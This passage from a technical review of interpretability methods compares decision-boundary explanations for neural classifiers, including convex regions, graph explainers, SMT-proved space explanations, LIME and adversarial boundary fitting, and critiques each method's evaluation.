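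The search labels each hyperplane with the class that has the second-highest score at the stopping point, which is the class on the far side. This may not be the class of the contrasting example. For instance, a line from a healthy retina to one disease may first enter the region of another disease, and the label then names that other disease. The labels show the user which foil each side of the region concerns. Lam and colleagues also suggest reporting how many images each side separates and how often each label occurs, which would show whether most of the hyperplanes are needed to exclude one particular class.

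Even a hyperplane that starts on the true boundary is an extrapolation outside its cell, and the patent application accordingly says that hyperplanes and boundary coincide only "sometimes". The choice of contrasting examples also matters, because the search misses any part of the boundary that does not lie behind one of them as seen from the seed.

The rest of the patented procedure is close to the published method. It records in two tables which images lie on the seed's side of each hyperplane and applies a similar greedy rule, with an upper limit on the number of sides. To use the region as a simplified classifier, the procedure can add unused hyperplanes that exclude no further reference images, which makes the region smaller and more conservative. To use the region as an explanation, it can instead drop any hyperplane that excludes no image by itself. Repeating the procedure from new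 seeds gives several regions, and a new image gets its class by a vote among the regions that contain it.

### Tests on VGG-19

Lam and colleagues tested the published version on VGG-19, an image network from 2014. They trained a separate network on each of four image collections: cats and dogs, faces labelled male or female, scans of retinas that were normal or had one of three diseases, and pictures of food and other things. They used 3,000 reference images for food and 2,500 per class for the others.

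The main test was whether an explanation computed for one image works for others. For each network, Lam and colleagues computed ten explanations per class from typical reference images and applied them to 1,000 new images. They kept the 20% of pixels most important in the heat map, blackened the rest, and compared the network's score for the predicted class before and after. The average drop is the mean relative fall in that score, with rises counted as zero, so lower is better. The average increase is the share of images whose score rose, so higher is better.

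| Images | Drop, convex regions | Drop, Grad-CAM | Increase, convex regions | Increase, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2.00% | 2.30% | 30.72% | 32.90% |
| Faces | 12.70% | 23.01% | 6.12% | 4.40% |
| Retinas | 12.57% | 35.34% | 27.54% | 22.02% |
| Food | 8.08% | 9.22% | 26.66% | 23.34% |

The convex regions did better than Grad-CAM in seven of the eight comparisons. Grad-CAM led only on the average increase for cats and dogs, by about two percentage points. Results varied by less than one point between the five runs, so this lead is probably not due to chance. On retinas, the convex regions had a large advantage over Grad-CAM but a smaller one over Score-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant that had a drop of 14.12% and an increase of 25.60%.

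The comparison also used the rival methods in an unusual way. Grad-CAM normally computes new channel weights for every image, which takes little time, but here it had to reuse the weights from the typical image whose feature map was closest. The results show that the weights from a convex region transfer better to other images, not that they give a better heat map than Grad-CAM does when used as intended. When Lam and colleagues tested heat maps only on the images for which they had computed them, Score-CAM had a slightly smaller drop on three of the four collections.

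Lam and colleagues also used the regions as classifiers, predicting the input's class for every image inside. Together, the regions covered at least 98.2% of new images, and their predictions matched the network's for 98.4% to 99.3% of those covered, depending on the collection. This is good evidence that a few regions can reproduce the networks' predictions on ordinary images. It is weaker evidence about the boundary, since a region can reproduce those predictions even if its sides don't coincide with the boundary.

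Agreement was low with very few sampled hyperplanes, rose with more, and levelled off by about 50. The fully connected layers of VGG-19 contain thousands of units, so the boundary may have an enormous number of pieces. If 50 samples are enough, either many of these pieces nearly line up or most of the images lie far from the places where they don't.

The method is worth using only when there are nonlinear layers between the feature map and the scores. VGG-19 has hidden layers of ReLU units there, but a ResNet has only averaging and one linear layer. For a ResNet with two classes, every sampled image would therefore give the same hyperplane, and the region would contain every image of the input's class.

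### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts reference images, so it depends on which images the researchers collected. A region that contains none of the 2,500 sampled cats may still contain cats of a kind that the sample lacks. The greedy rule also picks its hyperplanes to exclude those 2,500, so their absence is weak evidence that the region excludes other cats. The test on new images addresses this, but only for images from the same collection.

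Most of the region contains no images. In a space of d dimensions, a region needs at least d + 1 flat sides to be bounded. VGG-19's feature maps contain many thousands of numbers, so a region with at most 50 sides extends without limit in most directions. The reference images don't show what the network predicts there, so guaranteeing its prediction at every point of the region requires a proof rather than a count of images.

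Averaging the heat maps causes a different loss. For a healthy retina, one side of the region might separate it from one disease by the shape of a layer, and another side might separate it from a second disease by dark spots. The averaged map marks both areas but doesn't show which area distinguishes the retina from which disease, and that contrast was the reason for explaining the boundary. In the patent application, Lam and colleagues criticise Grad-CAM and three other methods for returning only one explanation when several factors contributed to a decision. Their procedure in the application draws one heat map per hyperplane and makes averaging optional. This version is preferable, at least when there are more than two classes.

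### The trouble with black pixels

The masking test has problems that affect all the methods in the comparison. The networks' training data did not include pictures that are 80% black. If the score falls, the black area may have hidden evidence for the class, or the network may simply handle such unfamiliar pictures badly. If the score rises, the black area may have hidden distracting evidence, or black surroundings may happen to resemble the training images of that class. The patent application raises the same objection to LIME and two other methods that explain a prediction by altering parts of the image, arguing that altered images "cannot fully simulate natural images", but the objection applies equally to tests that use altered images.

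The average increase also doesn't depend on how large each rise is. A rise from 0.997 to 0.998 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and when a network is almost certain, its score has little room to rise. Lam and colleagues give this as the reason for a poor result on food images in a related test. Grad-CAM's lead on cats and dogs calls for caution for the same reason, since the network there classified 98.8% of new images correctly and probably gave most of them scores close to 1.

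Another weakness is specific to convex regions. Masking an image changes its feature map, which may then leave the region. If it does, the hyperplanes no longer describe why the network classifies the masked image as it does, and a high score could have some other cause. A more relevant test would check whether the masked image's feature map stays inside the region.

### A test with people

Lam and colleagues also asked 20 people with no knowledge of retinal disease to tell normal retinas from diseased ones. Each person had ten minutes to read a tutorial, then answered 50 questions while seeing the network's predictions. They then answered the same questions in a new order, this time with the option of viewing heat maps and similar images. Confident answers earned two points if correct and lost two if wrong. The network was 97% accurate, but the researchers told participants it was only 80%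 accurate. Participants who looked at the explanations more often showed greater improvement.

This doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. Everyone took the test without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The participants also chose how often to look at the explanations, and the more diligent ones may have improved for other reasons. Above all, anything that persuaded people to trust a network they wrongly believed to be mediocre would have raised their scores, faithful or not.

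### Using the region to find edges in a graph

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of region to networks that classify graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule joined by bonds. A network might predict whether the molecule causes mutations. The paper's method, RCExplainer, looks for a small set of edges that is enough on its own to preserve the prediction, and that changes the prediction when removed.

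For each class, RCExplainer samples 50 hyperplanes in the feature space after the last graph-processing layer, using the gradient of the difference between the top two scores. It applies the same greedy rule, but looks for a region that covers many graphs of the class instead of a region around a particular input. It then sets those graphs aside and repeats the search on the rest until it has covered every graph of the class.

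A second, much smaller neural network then learns to pick the edges. For each edge, it receives the features of the edge's two nodes and outputs a probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. The explanation consists of all edges with a probability above 0.5. During training, the method forms two versions of each graph. In the kept graph, every edge is weighted by its probability, and in the remainder, by one minus that probability.

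Let Bᵢ be the value of w·z + b for the region's hyperplane i, where z is a graph's position in feature space. Two graphs are on the same side of the hyperplane if their values of Bᵢ have the same sign. Training minimises two main quantities, where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns large negative numbers into values near 0 and large positive ones into values near 1:

- the average over all hyperplanes of σ(−Bᵢ(original) × Bᵢ(kept)), which is small when the kept graph is on the original's side of every hyperplane;
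- the minimum over all hyperplanes of σ(Bᵢ(original) × Bᵢ(remainder)), which is small when the remainder has crossed at least one hyperplane.

Suppose a region has two sides and the original graph has the values 2 and 1. If the kept graph has 1.5 and 0.5, the average is (σ(−3) + σ(−0.5))/2 = 0.21. If the remainder has −1 and 0.8, the minimum of σ(−2) and σ(0.8) is 0.12. Both are low because the kept graph stayed inside the region and the remainder left through the first side. Two further terms favour explanations with few edges and push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. For whole-graph classification, Bajaj and colleagues gave the minimum nine times the weight of the average, so training emphasised making the remainder leave far more than making the kept graph stay.

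A point can leave the region without leaving the class. In the two-unit network with the margin ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, every point with x₁ > 1 belongs to A, so this half-plane is a valid convex region for A. Moving a point from (2, 2) to (0.5, 2) takes it out of the region, but the margin is 1.5 and the prediction is still A. Since RCExplainer usually needs several regions per class, the remainder may fall in another region of the same class. Some of the hyperplanes may also not be boundaries, because they come from each sampled graph's own cell.

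To test whether the regions help, Bajaj and colleagues trained a version of the explainer without them. They trained this version directly on the network's confidence, to raise it for the kept graph and lower it for the remainder. On two collections of about 4,000 molecules each, the full method chose edges whose removal reduced the network's confidence more. Its explanations also changed less when the researchers added noise to the molecules without changing the prediction. These results support training against hyperplanes that many graphs share, but hyperplanes from a simple linear classifier fitted to the same features might have worked as well as the network's own boundaries. Stability under noise also doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, since an explainer that always marked the same kind of bond would be very stable.

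Deleting edges raises the same doubt as blacking out pixels, because a molecule with some of its bonds missing may not be a real molecule. But the method is fast once trained, taking about 0.01 seconds to explain a molecule, while four of the five rival methods took between 1.2 and 77.8 seconds.

Bajaj and colleagues also adapt RCExplainer to a chosen foil. The method computes both main quantities using only the hyperplane that separates the predicted class from the foil, so it searches for edges that place the graph in the predicted class rather than the foil. This restores the contrast that averaged heat maps lose. On graphs with planted patterns, it picked out the pattern that the two classes did not share. The adaptation requires a region with a side between those two classes, which the greedy rule doesn't guarantee.

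### Later methods

In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) name Lam and colleagues' method as a predecessor but drop the requirement that a region contain only one class. The sides of their region are places where a unit switches on or off, rather than places where the prediction changes. They measure the distance between two images by counting the units that differ in state. For a given image, they take its five to ten nearest neighbours by this measure and consider only the units that have the same state in the whole group. From these, they keep about 9 to 15 whose states are rarest among all other images. The region is every point where these units have those states.

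Choosing the units is easier than choosing hyperplanes for coverage. Each unit contributes to the objective independently, so the greedy choice is provably optimal. The region is convex if all the units belong to the next layer, but it may not be if some are deeper.

The groups often had a clear theme. One region contained pictures from the classes "oboe" and "stage" that showed a person with a stick-like object. Such a region can help explain a mistake by showing what the network treats as common to images of different classes. But it doesn't explain what separates the two classes, because Chang and colleagues' regions can extend across the boundary between them.

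Two other methods for graphs pursue related aims without convex regions. *COMBINEX* (2025) changes the features of nodes as well as the edges, so it could explain a prediction that depends on an atom's type as well as its bonds. *COMRECGC* (2025) argues that methods which explain one graph at a time, including RCExplainer, produce too many explanations for anyone to understand the model as a whole. RCExplainer's regions are common to many graphs, but the user still sees a separate set of edges for each graph. *COMRECGC* instead looks for a few changes that would each turn many rejected graphs into accepted ones.

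Woods and colleagues describe a single cell exactly instead of sampling. They list the cell's inequalities and also propose describing it by its corner points, which give a lower and an upper limit for each input. They do this once for the whole cell and once for the part of it where the network predicts the class in question. Ranges are much easier to read than inequalities with a weight for every input, but they can include points outside the region. In the two-unit network, the part of the first cell that belongs to B is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both inputs range from 0 to 1. The point (0.9, 0.9) is within both ranges, but the network assigns it to A.

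## Regions whose class is proved

Lam and colleagues checked their convex regions against a few thousand images. Suppose we draw 3,000 random points from such a region and the network assigns them all to class A. If 0.1% of the region belonged to other classes, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But no number of samples can show that the share is zero, and even a tiny share matters, because small random changes to an image can easily miss a boundary very close to it.

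A proof covers every point of a region, including points nobody would think to sample. Labbaf and colleagues compute what they call space explanations. A space explanation is a condition that guarantees a particular class for every permitted input that meets it. Their tool relies on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution.

### From one input to a region

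Their toy network has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

The score of A is h₁ − 4h₂, the score of B is −h₁ + 4h₂, and ties are classified as A. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the score of A is 5, the score of B is −5, and the class is A.

The method first writes the network as constraints, including the on and off states of its ReLU units. Further constraints set the input ranges and require some class to score higher than A. These constraints have solutions because the network assigns some inputs to B. The method then adds x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, which leaves no solution, and the solver produces a proof of this.

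Running the network once would tell us this much, so the useful part is the proof. B can win only if h₂ is positive, which requires x₂ to be greater than x₁ + x₃. Since x₂ is at most 4, x₁ + x₃ would have to be less than 4. In our input x₁ + x₃ is exactly 4, so B cannot win.

This argument uses only one fact about the input, that x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Any other input that satisfies this inequality leads to the same contradiction, so its class is also A. Logicians call such a condition a Craig interpolant. It follows from the original input, is incompatible with the network predicting any other class, and contains only variables that both sets of constraints share, which here are the network's inputs.

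One proof can give several interpolants. For the input (2, 1, 3), x₁ + x₃ is 5, but under the network's constraints B wins only when this sum is below 4, so the edge of the region can be anywhere from 4 to 5. Labbaf and colleagues offer algorithms that choose different interpolants, from "strong" conditions with small regions to "weak" ones with large regions.

### Explanations that treat features one at a time

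Earlier logical methods free features one at a time. After freeing each feature, they use a solver to check whether the class could change, and if so, they fix the feature again. A refinement gives each feature an interval instead of a single value. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) compares these methods on the same toy network.

We can calculate how much of the cube of possible inputs each explanation covers. When h₂ is positive, A wins if 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which simplifies to 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂. When h₂ is zero, A always wins and this inequality also holds, so the inequality describes A's whole region.

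| Explanation of (1, 1, 3) | Condition | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| Intervals | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 19% |
| Interpolant | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
| A's whole region | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The intervals don't capture how a high x₁ can make up for a low x₃. Choosing better intervals would help only a little. The largest box that contains this input and lies entirely in A's region fills 40% of the cube, because its sides must be parallel to the axes and the boundary is slanted. The result also depends on the order in which the method frees or widens the features, since changing one feature early leaves less room for later ones.

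### The gap between two regions

Suppose a classifier is proved to predict A throughout one region and B throughout another. A small enough change to an input inside either region can't switch the prediction, so the boundary must lie in the gap between the regions or along their edges.

In the toy network, x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ guarantees class A, because it turns the second unit off. x₂ > 1.5(x₁ + x₃) guarantees class B, because 4x₂ is then greater than 6x₁ + 6x₃. The gap between these regions takes up 9% of the cube, and the true boundary, x₂ = 1.5x₁ + 1.25x₃, runs through it. Labbaf and colleagues started from the inputs (1, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 0) and computed regions that together filled almost the whole cube.

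With more than two classes, the gap must still contain a boundary, but not necessarily one between A and B, because A and B may not be adjacent.

### The heart-attack network

In their main example, Labbaf and colleagues explained a network's predictions for 303 patients. The network has one hidden layer of 50 units and uses 13 features to predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of a heart attack. The table gives averages per patient.

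| Method | Features no longer fixed to one value | Inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation was fastest and let every feature vary, but its formulas were over five times as long. Neither method's regions contained the other's, so neither method was strictly more general. Starting the interpolation from an interval explanation instead of a single patient gave a strictly larger region but took 2.53 seconds.

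To show how two features interact, the method can keep the other eleven at the patient's values and generalise only those two. The resulting regions had slanted and bent edges that closely followed the network's boundary, for example for age and cholesterol. Labbaf and colleagues say that some of these relations resemble real-world phenomena, such as a high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. Doctors, however, usually worry about high blood pressure. The proof guarantees that the network behaves this way when the other eleven features have those values, but it does not show that the relation makes medical sense.

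Explanations took about 0.3 seconds for a network that predicts obesity levels, with 15 inputs and 40 hidden units in three layers. They took about 10 seconds for one that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units.

### Making the formulas readable

A formula with 51 inequalities over 13 features is too long for a person to take in, and for digits the weakest algorithm produced an average of 67,331 inequalities. Removing every inequality that is unnecessary for the proof shortens the formula and also enlarges the region. For one of the algorithms, this cut the heart-attack formulas from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but it took 17 seconds per patient. It timed out on the two larger networks.

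Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, instead extract simple geometric objects from the region. One is the longest straight segment inside it, which they interpret as a linear relation between features. With both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one such segment is

cholesterol = −0.096 × age + 0.24, for ages from 0.3 to 1.

This is short, and the class is guaranteed along the whole segment, but the segment is weak evidence of a relation between the two features. A rectangle 0.7 wide and 0.067 high has a diagonal with the same slope, even though its two features vary independently. Leopardi and colleagues discount regions that are nearly spherical, but this doesn't rule out long rectangles. An explanation of the boundary also needs the direction in which the class changes, and the segment shows a direction in which it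 stays the same.

For digits, Leopardi and colleagues extract the darkest image in the region, measured by the length of its vector of pixel values. Pixels that stay bright are necessary to the explanation. Strong algorithms gave dense, recognisable digits and weak ones gave sparse, fuzzy images, so they consider the strong explanations more suitable. But a stronger explanation has a smaller region, so its darkest image has to be closer to the original. The strongest possible explanation, a region containing only the original image, would return the original digit unchanged without explaining its classification.

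### A proved class but a sampled size

Leopardi and colleagues also estimated how much of the input space the heart-attack regions fill, by drawing random points and counting how many landed inside. On average, the regions filled 0.35% of the space with the weak algorithm and 0.00077% with the strong one. A box that spans 65% of each of the 13 input ranges has about the same volume as the weak algorithm's average region, so 0.35% is less tiny than it sounds. But the gap between one high-risk region and one low-risk region of that size would still take up more than 99% of the space. Using many regions could narrow the gap, because any two proved regions for the same class can be merged without losing the guarantee.

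Other methods aim for this kind of coverage from the start. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) replaces the network's output with a linear lower bound on the margin. Wherever this bound is positive, the class is certain. In the toy network, the sum inside the second unit ranges from −8 to 4, so h₂ is at most (−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 8)/3. Substituting this upper bound for h₂ proves A wherever 10x₁ + 7x₃ ≥ 4x₂ + 32. This condition misses some inputs in A, such as (1, 1, 3), where the left side is 31 and the right side is 36. Splitting the cube by whether the second unit is on or off makes the bound exact.

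The method repeats such splits and returns a union of polytopes. *PREMAP* (2024) extends the approach to unions guaranteed to contain the whole region of a class, as well as ones guaranteed to lie inside it. These methods decide when to stop by using samples to estimate how much of the class they have covered, but the guarantee about the class doesn't depend on the samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) points out that this sampling can limit the size of network they can handle.

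### Deeper networks

Labbaf and colleagues compared how their interpolation method scales with how VeriX does, a tool that frees one pixel at a time. As the digit images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX slowed sharply while interpolation hardly slowed. When the number of hidden layers increased from one to four, interpolation slowed down more. The solver may have to consider both states of every ReLU unit, and the combinations multiply from layer to layer.

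Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the original input to reduce this work. They can have the solver first try the state each unit has at that input, which affects the search but not the validity of the result. They can also fix a unit in that state and add the corresponding inequality to the explanation. They prove that the explanation with this inequality still guarantees the class for the original network.

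For (1, 1, 3) in the toy network, the first unit is on and the second is off. Fixing both rules out B, so the explanation consists only of the added inequalities, 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. This region fills 83% of the cube, more than the interpolant did. But in a large network, fixing every unit confines the explanation to the input's cell, which may be tiny. OpenBox can describe that cell without a solver.

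Kolárik and colleagues therefore search for a slightly altered input with a different class and free only the units whose state differs between the two inputs. This lets the region extend across the cell edges on the way to the boundary. They report that guidance made the solver faster by orders of magnitude. They applied the framework to fully connected networks with up to 14 layers, on data that included small photographs and road signs.

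Kolárik and colleagues concede that the formulas remain as complex as before. Their proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer rounds, so an input right at the edge of a proved region could still get a different class in practice. The researchers note that modelling the rounding would make solving and interpolation much harder.

### Logical contrasts between two classes

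A space explanation guarantees that A beats every other class, so it doesn't isolate what separates A from a particular foil, B. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) draw on Lipton to define a contrast between two whole classes. Their answer has three parts: a condition specific to A, a condition specific to B, and a context that both classes share. Together with the context, A's condition must describe exactly the inputs in A but not B, and B's condition must describe exactly those in B but not A. The authors choose the answer with the shortest total length and break ties in favour of the longest context. In a contrast between cats and dogs, "cannot fly" belongs in the context because it distinguishes both from crows but not from each other.

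This method was applied to a small decision tree that identifies species of iris. The shared context for versicolor and virginica is a petal longer than 2.45 cm. If the petal is also no longer than 4.75 cm, the tree classifies the flower as versicolor when the petal is at most 1.65 cm wide and as virginica when it is wider. For petals longer than 4.75 cm, the tree uses another yes-or-no test. These rules fully describe how the tree separates the two species.

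The formula is also easy to misread. Geibinger and colleagues say that one versicolor flower would have been classified as virginica if its petal had been longer than 4.75 cm. By their own formula, the flower would still have been classified as versicolor because it passes the other test. Their program had found a change in the petal's width, not its length.

Finding the shortest contrast is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. The experiments used trees of depth three or four, and an exact formula for a class in a large neural network would be far too long to start from. Space explanations could use part of this idea by having the solver's constraints require B, rather than any class other than A, to score higher than A. The proof would then give a region where A is certain to score at least as high as B.

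### Concepts instead of pixels

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the logical definitions to concepts. The method gets a direction for each concept from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and translates between CLIP's feature space and that of the network being explained. It can then erase a concept from an image's features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

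Checking an abductive explanation strictly requires trying every combination of the other concepts. For an explanation of two concepts from a vocabulary of 300, that is 2²⁹⁸ combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They report evidence for this assumption, but it is doubtful for classes that look alike. Visser and colleagues found a concept in pictures of beagles that counted strongly in favour of foxhound, and restoring such a concept could change the prediction.

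Canizales and colleagues explain groups of images by counting how often each explanation recurs among images that the network treats alike, such as lakes it mistakes for forest. They left out images for which the method could find no explanation. In most of the groups they tested, ten or fewer explanations covered every remaining image. Short explanations usually covered more images than long ones.

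This coverage is a count of images, like that of Lam and colleagues, and there is no proof for the inputs between them. Some of the common explanations were strange, such as one for lakes mistaken for forest that combined smoke, rat and duck. The network may really respond to something like these concepts, or the translation to and from CLIP may be inaccurate. Canizales and colleagues suggest inaccurate translation as a reason why one type of network had more implausible explanations than the others.

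## Straight boundaries fitted from outside the model

Proving anything about a network's regions requires its weights. Users who can only query the model can still estimate the boundary by having it classify inputs they choose and fitting a hyperplane to the results. Their choice of inputs largely determines what the hyperplane describes.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this kind. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of an input by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a picture. The model gives the probability of one class for each copy, and LIME fits a weighted sum of a few words or patches to these probabilities. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), so a small σ restricts the fit to the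 closest copies.

Fitting a straight boundary from outside the model can expose serious faults. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of posts containing that word were in the atheism class.

However, LIME describes the model's probabilities around the input, and the boundary may be some distance away. The two-unit network with the margin ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 assigns the input (−0.5, −1) to B, and the nearest boundary point is (1, −1), on the piece x₁ = 1. The table gives the weights from fitting a linear function to the margin at points spread evenly over a square.

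| Square | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Side 0.8, centred on the input | 0 | 0 |
| Side 6, centred on the input | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Side 0.8, centred on (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The margin is −1 everywhere in the first square, so the fit finds no boundary. The second square contains parts of all three pieces of the boundary, and x₂ gets about two-thirds of the weight of x₁, although the nearest piece does not depend on x₂. Only the fit in the third square is correct.

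Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found the same problem on artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes. LIME's lines for three widely separated inputs had similar slopes, although the boundary ran in a different direction near each input. Reducing σ helped, but not enough. They therefore searched in growing spheres around the input until they found a point of the other class, then fitted a line to new points sampled around it. On credit data, this method scored 0.85 for agreement with the model near the input, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a smaller σ. The test used points around the input, where LIME concentrates its fit, so the result is good evidence for sampling at the boundary.

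LIME also alters words and patches only by removing them, so its explanations can't include features that are missing from the input. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly by the strokes it lacks. Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Decision Boundary Approximation*, fitted lines at the boundary for handwritten digits and found that the explanations could include such absent features. The thesis describes the fit as a contrast between cases similar to the input and cases just across the nearest part of the boundary.

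### Searching, sampling and fitting

Vlassopoulos and colleagues developed this method further in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. The version for tables of numbers has three steps:

1. Find the training examples of the other class that are closest to the input. On the straight line from the input to each of them, search for the boundary by repeated halving. Keep the boundary point closest to the input.
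2. Generate several hundred points around this boundary point and have the model classify them.
3. Use logistic regression to fit a hyperplane that separates the two classes in this sample.

The method needs only the model's predicted classes, not its probabilities, which fits the view that only the boundary matters. It also needs training data, which an outside user may not have.

The number of points needed to fill a ball evenly grows exponentially with the number of features. To avoid this, the second step raises and lowers each feature of the boundary point in turn by a fixed amount, then takes random weighted averages of the resulting points. The amount is proportional to the distance between the input and the boundary point. The method tries several proportions and keeps the one whose hyperplane gives the shortest route from the input to the boundary.

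For one patient in a heart-disease dataset, this method gave the number of major blood vessels a large positive weight, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Both could be correct, because LIME describes how the probability changes near the patient and this method describes the boundary. LIME's weight would mislead anyone who used it to work out what would change the prediction.

Such conflicts may be uncommon. Vlassopoulos and colleagues moved each input in the direction given by each method's explanation and measured the distance to the boundary. Over all the heart patients, the average was 1.18 for their method and 1.30 for LIME. The gap was much larger for data on irregular heartbeats, at 1.03 against 2.92, and 9.9% of LIME's directions never reached the boundary. The test favours the new method, though, because that method chooses how widely to spread its sample by minimising the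 same distance that the test measures.

### Attributes instead of pixels

For pictures, the method runs its search and sampling in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list. The latent space is the space of these lists. To classify a point in this space, the method rebuilds a picture from it and submits the picture to the model.

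The user also labels some pictures by whether they show an attribute, such as a smile. Logistic regression uses these labels to learn a direction in the latent space for each attribute. The sampling step moves the boundary point along these directions instead of changing one number at a time. The final fit uses the predicted attributes as its features, so the explanation is a list of weights for attributes the user chose.

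Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested this on a network that separates smiling women from all other faces. The network's prediction stayed the same after compression and rebuilding for 91% of the pictures, and the researchers explained 30 of those. Gender and smiling had large weights, as they should. The network also responded to open mouths and to blur. A heat map could not have shown the response to blur, because blur affects the whole picture.

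LIME gave similar results when run in the same latent space with the same attributes. Its directions reached the boundary at an average distance of 2.1, compared with 2.0 for the new method. For these faces, moving the sample to the boundary therefore added little to what the latent space and the attributes already provided. The new method had a larger advantage on artificial pictures of irises, for which the experimenters had set the true boundary.

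The attributes can also be misleading. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that if all the men in the labelled pictures have short hair, the direction for "male" will also represent short hair. Their own result may have the same problem. People often open their mouths when they smile, so part of the weight on open mouths may be due to smiling.

### Pairs of adversarial points

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) finds the boundary with adversarial attacks, which are procedures for finding a small change that alters a model's prediction. It first creates 150 neighbours of the input by adding a little random noise. An attack moves each neighbour across the boundary, and a second attack moves the resulting point back. The end points of the two attacks lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. Logistic regression then fits a hyperplane to the 150 pairs.

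With more than two classes, the second attack targets the original class, because it might otherwise end in a third class. The first attack has no fixed target, so different neighbours may cross into different classes. To compare A with a particular foil, a user would have to direct the first attack at that foil.

The researchers used six public datasets, which cover credit defaults, incomes, breast tumours, mushrooms, cars and forest cover. On each, they trained an ordinary fully connected network and two networks that use attention, TabNet and TabTransformer. They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 if the fitted model exactly reproduces the network's probabilities near the input and 0 if it does no better than a constant. To measure stability, they added slight noise to the input and compared the five most important features before and after. The stability score is the number of features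 that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Method | Access to the model | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD attack | gradients | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, DeepFool attack | gradients | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE, FGSM attack | gradients | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump attack | queries only | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | queries only | 0.502 | 0.878 |
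| GLIME | queries only | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| USLIME | queries only | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| CALIME | queries and reference data | 0.612 | 0.435 |

GLIME, USLIME and CALIME are variants of LIME that choose their samples differently. At least one version of ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks. ABLE ranked first in stability for 12 networks, including four ties.

Three of the four versions use the network's gradients, which outsiders don't have. The version that uses only queries had higher fidelity than all four competing methods on 12 of the 18 networks, but it was no more stable on average than GLIME. It took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

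The fidelity scores also exaggerate the difference, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within 0.2 of the input, on a scale where each feature has a standard deviation of 1, whereas LIME normally samples far more widely. Most functions are nearly straight over such a short distance, so ABLE had an easier task. The scores also compare probabilities near the input, so they don't measure how far the fitted hyperplane is from the boundary.

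### From local fits to a whole separation

*Visual Analysis of Class Separations with Locally Linear Segments*, by Ma and Maciejewski, presents a tool that shows how the pieces of a boundary join up, which a collection of local fits does not show. The tool first trains a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary can be curved, to separate one class from the rest. It then starts from the support vectors, the training examples that determine this boundary.

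For each starting point, the tool takes the nine nearest examples of the same class and the ten nearest of other classes, and fits a linear boundary to these 20 examples, counting the starting point. It then merges neighbouring segments if one linear boundary classifies more than 90% of their combined examples correctly. Each remaining example joins the segment with the closest starting point.

Each segment appears on screen as a circle, and the line between two circles bends according to the angle between the two segments' hyperplanes. The user can choose a route from one segment to another and view the data side-on at each step.

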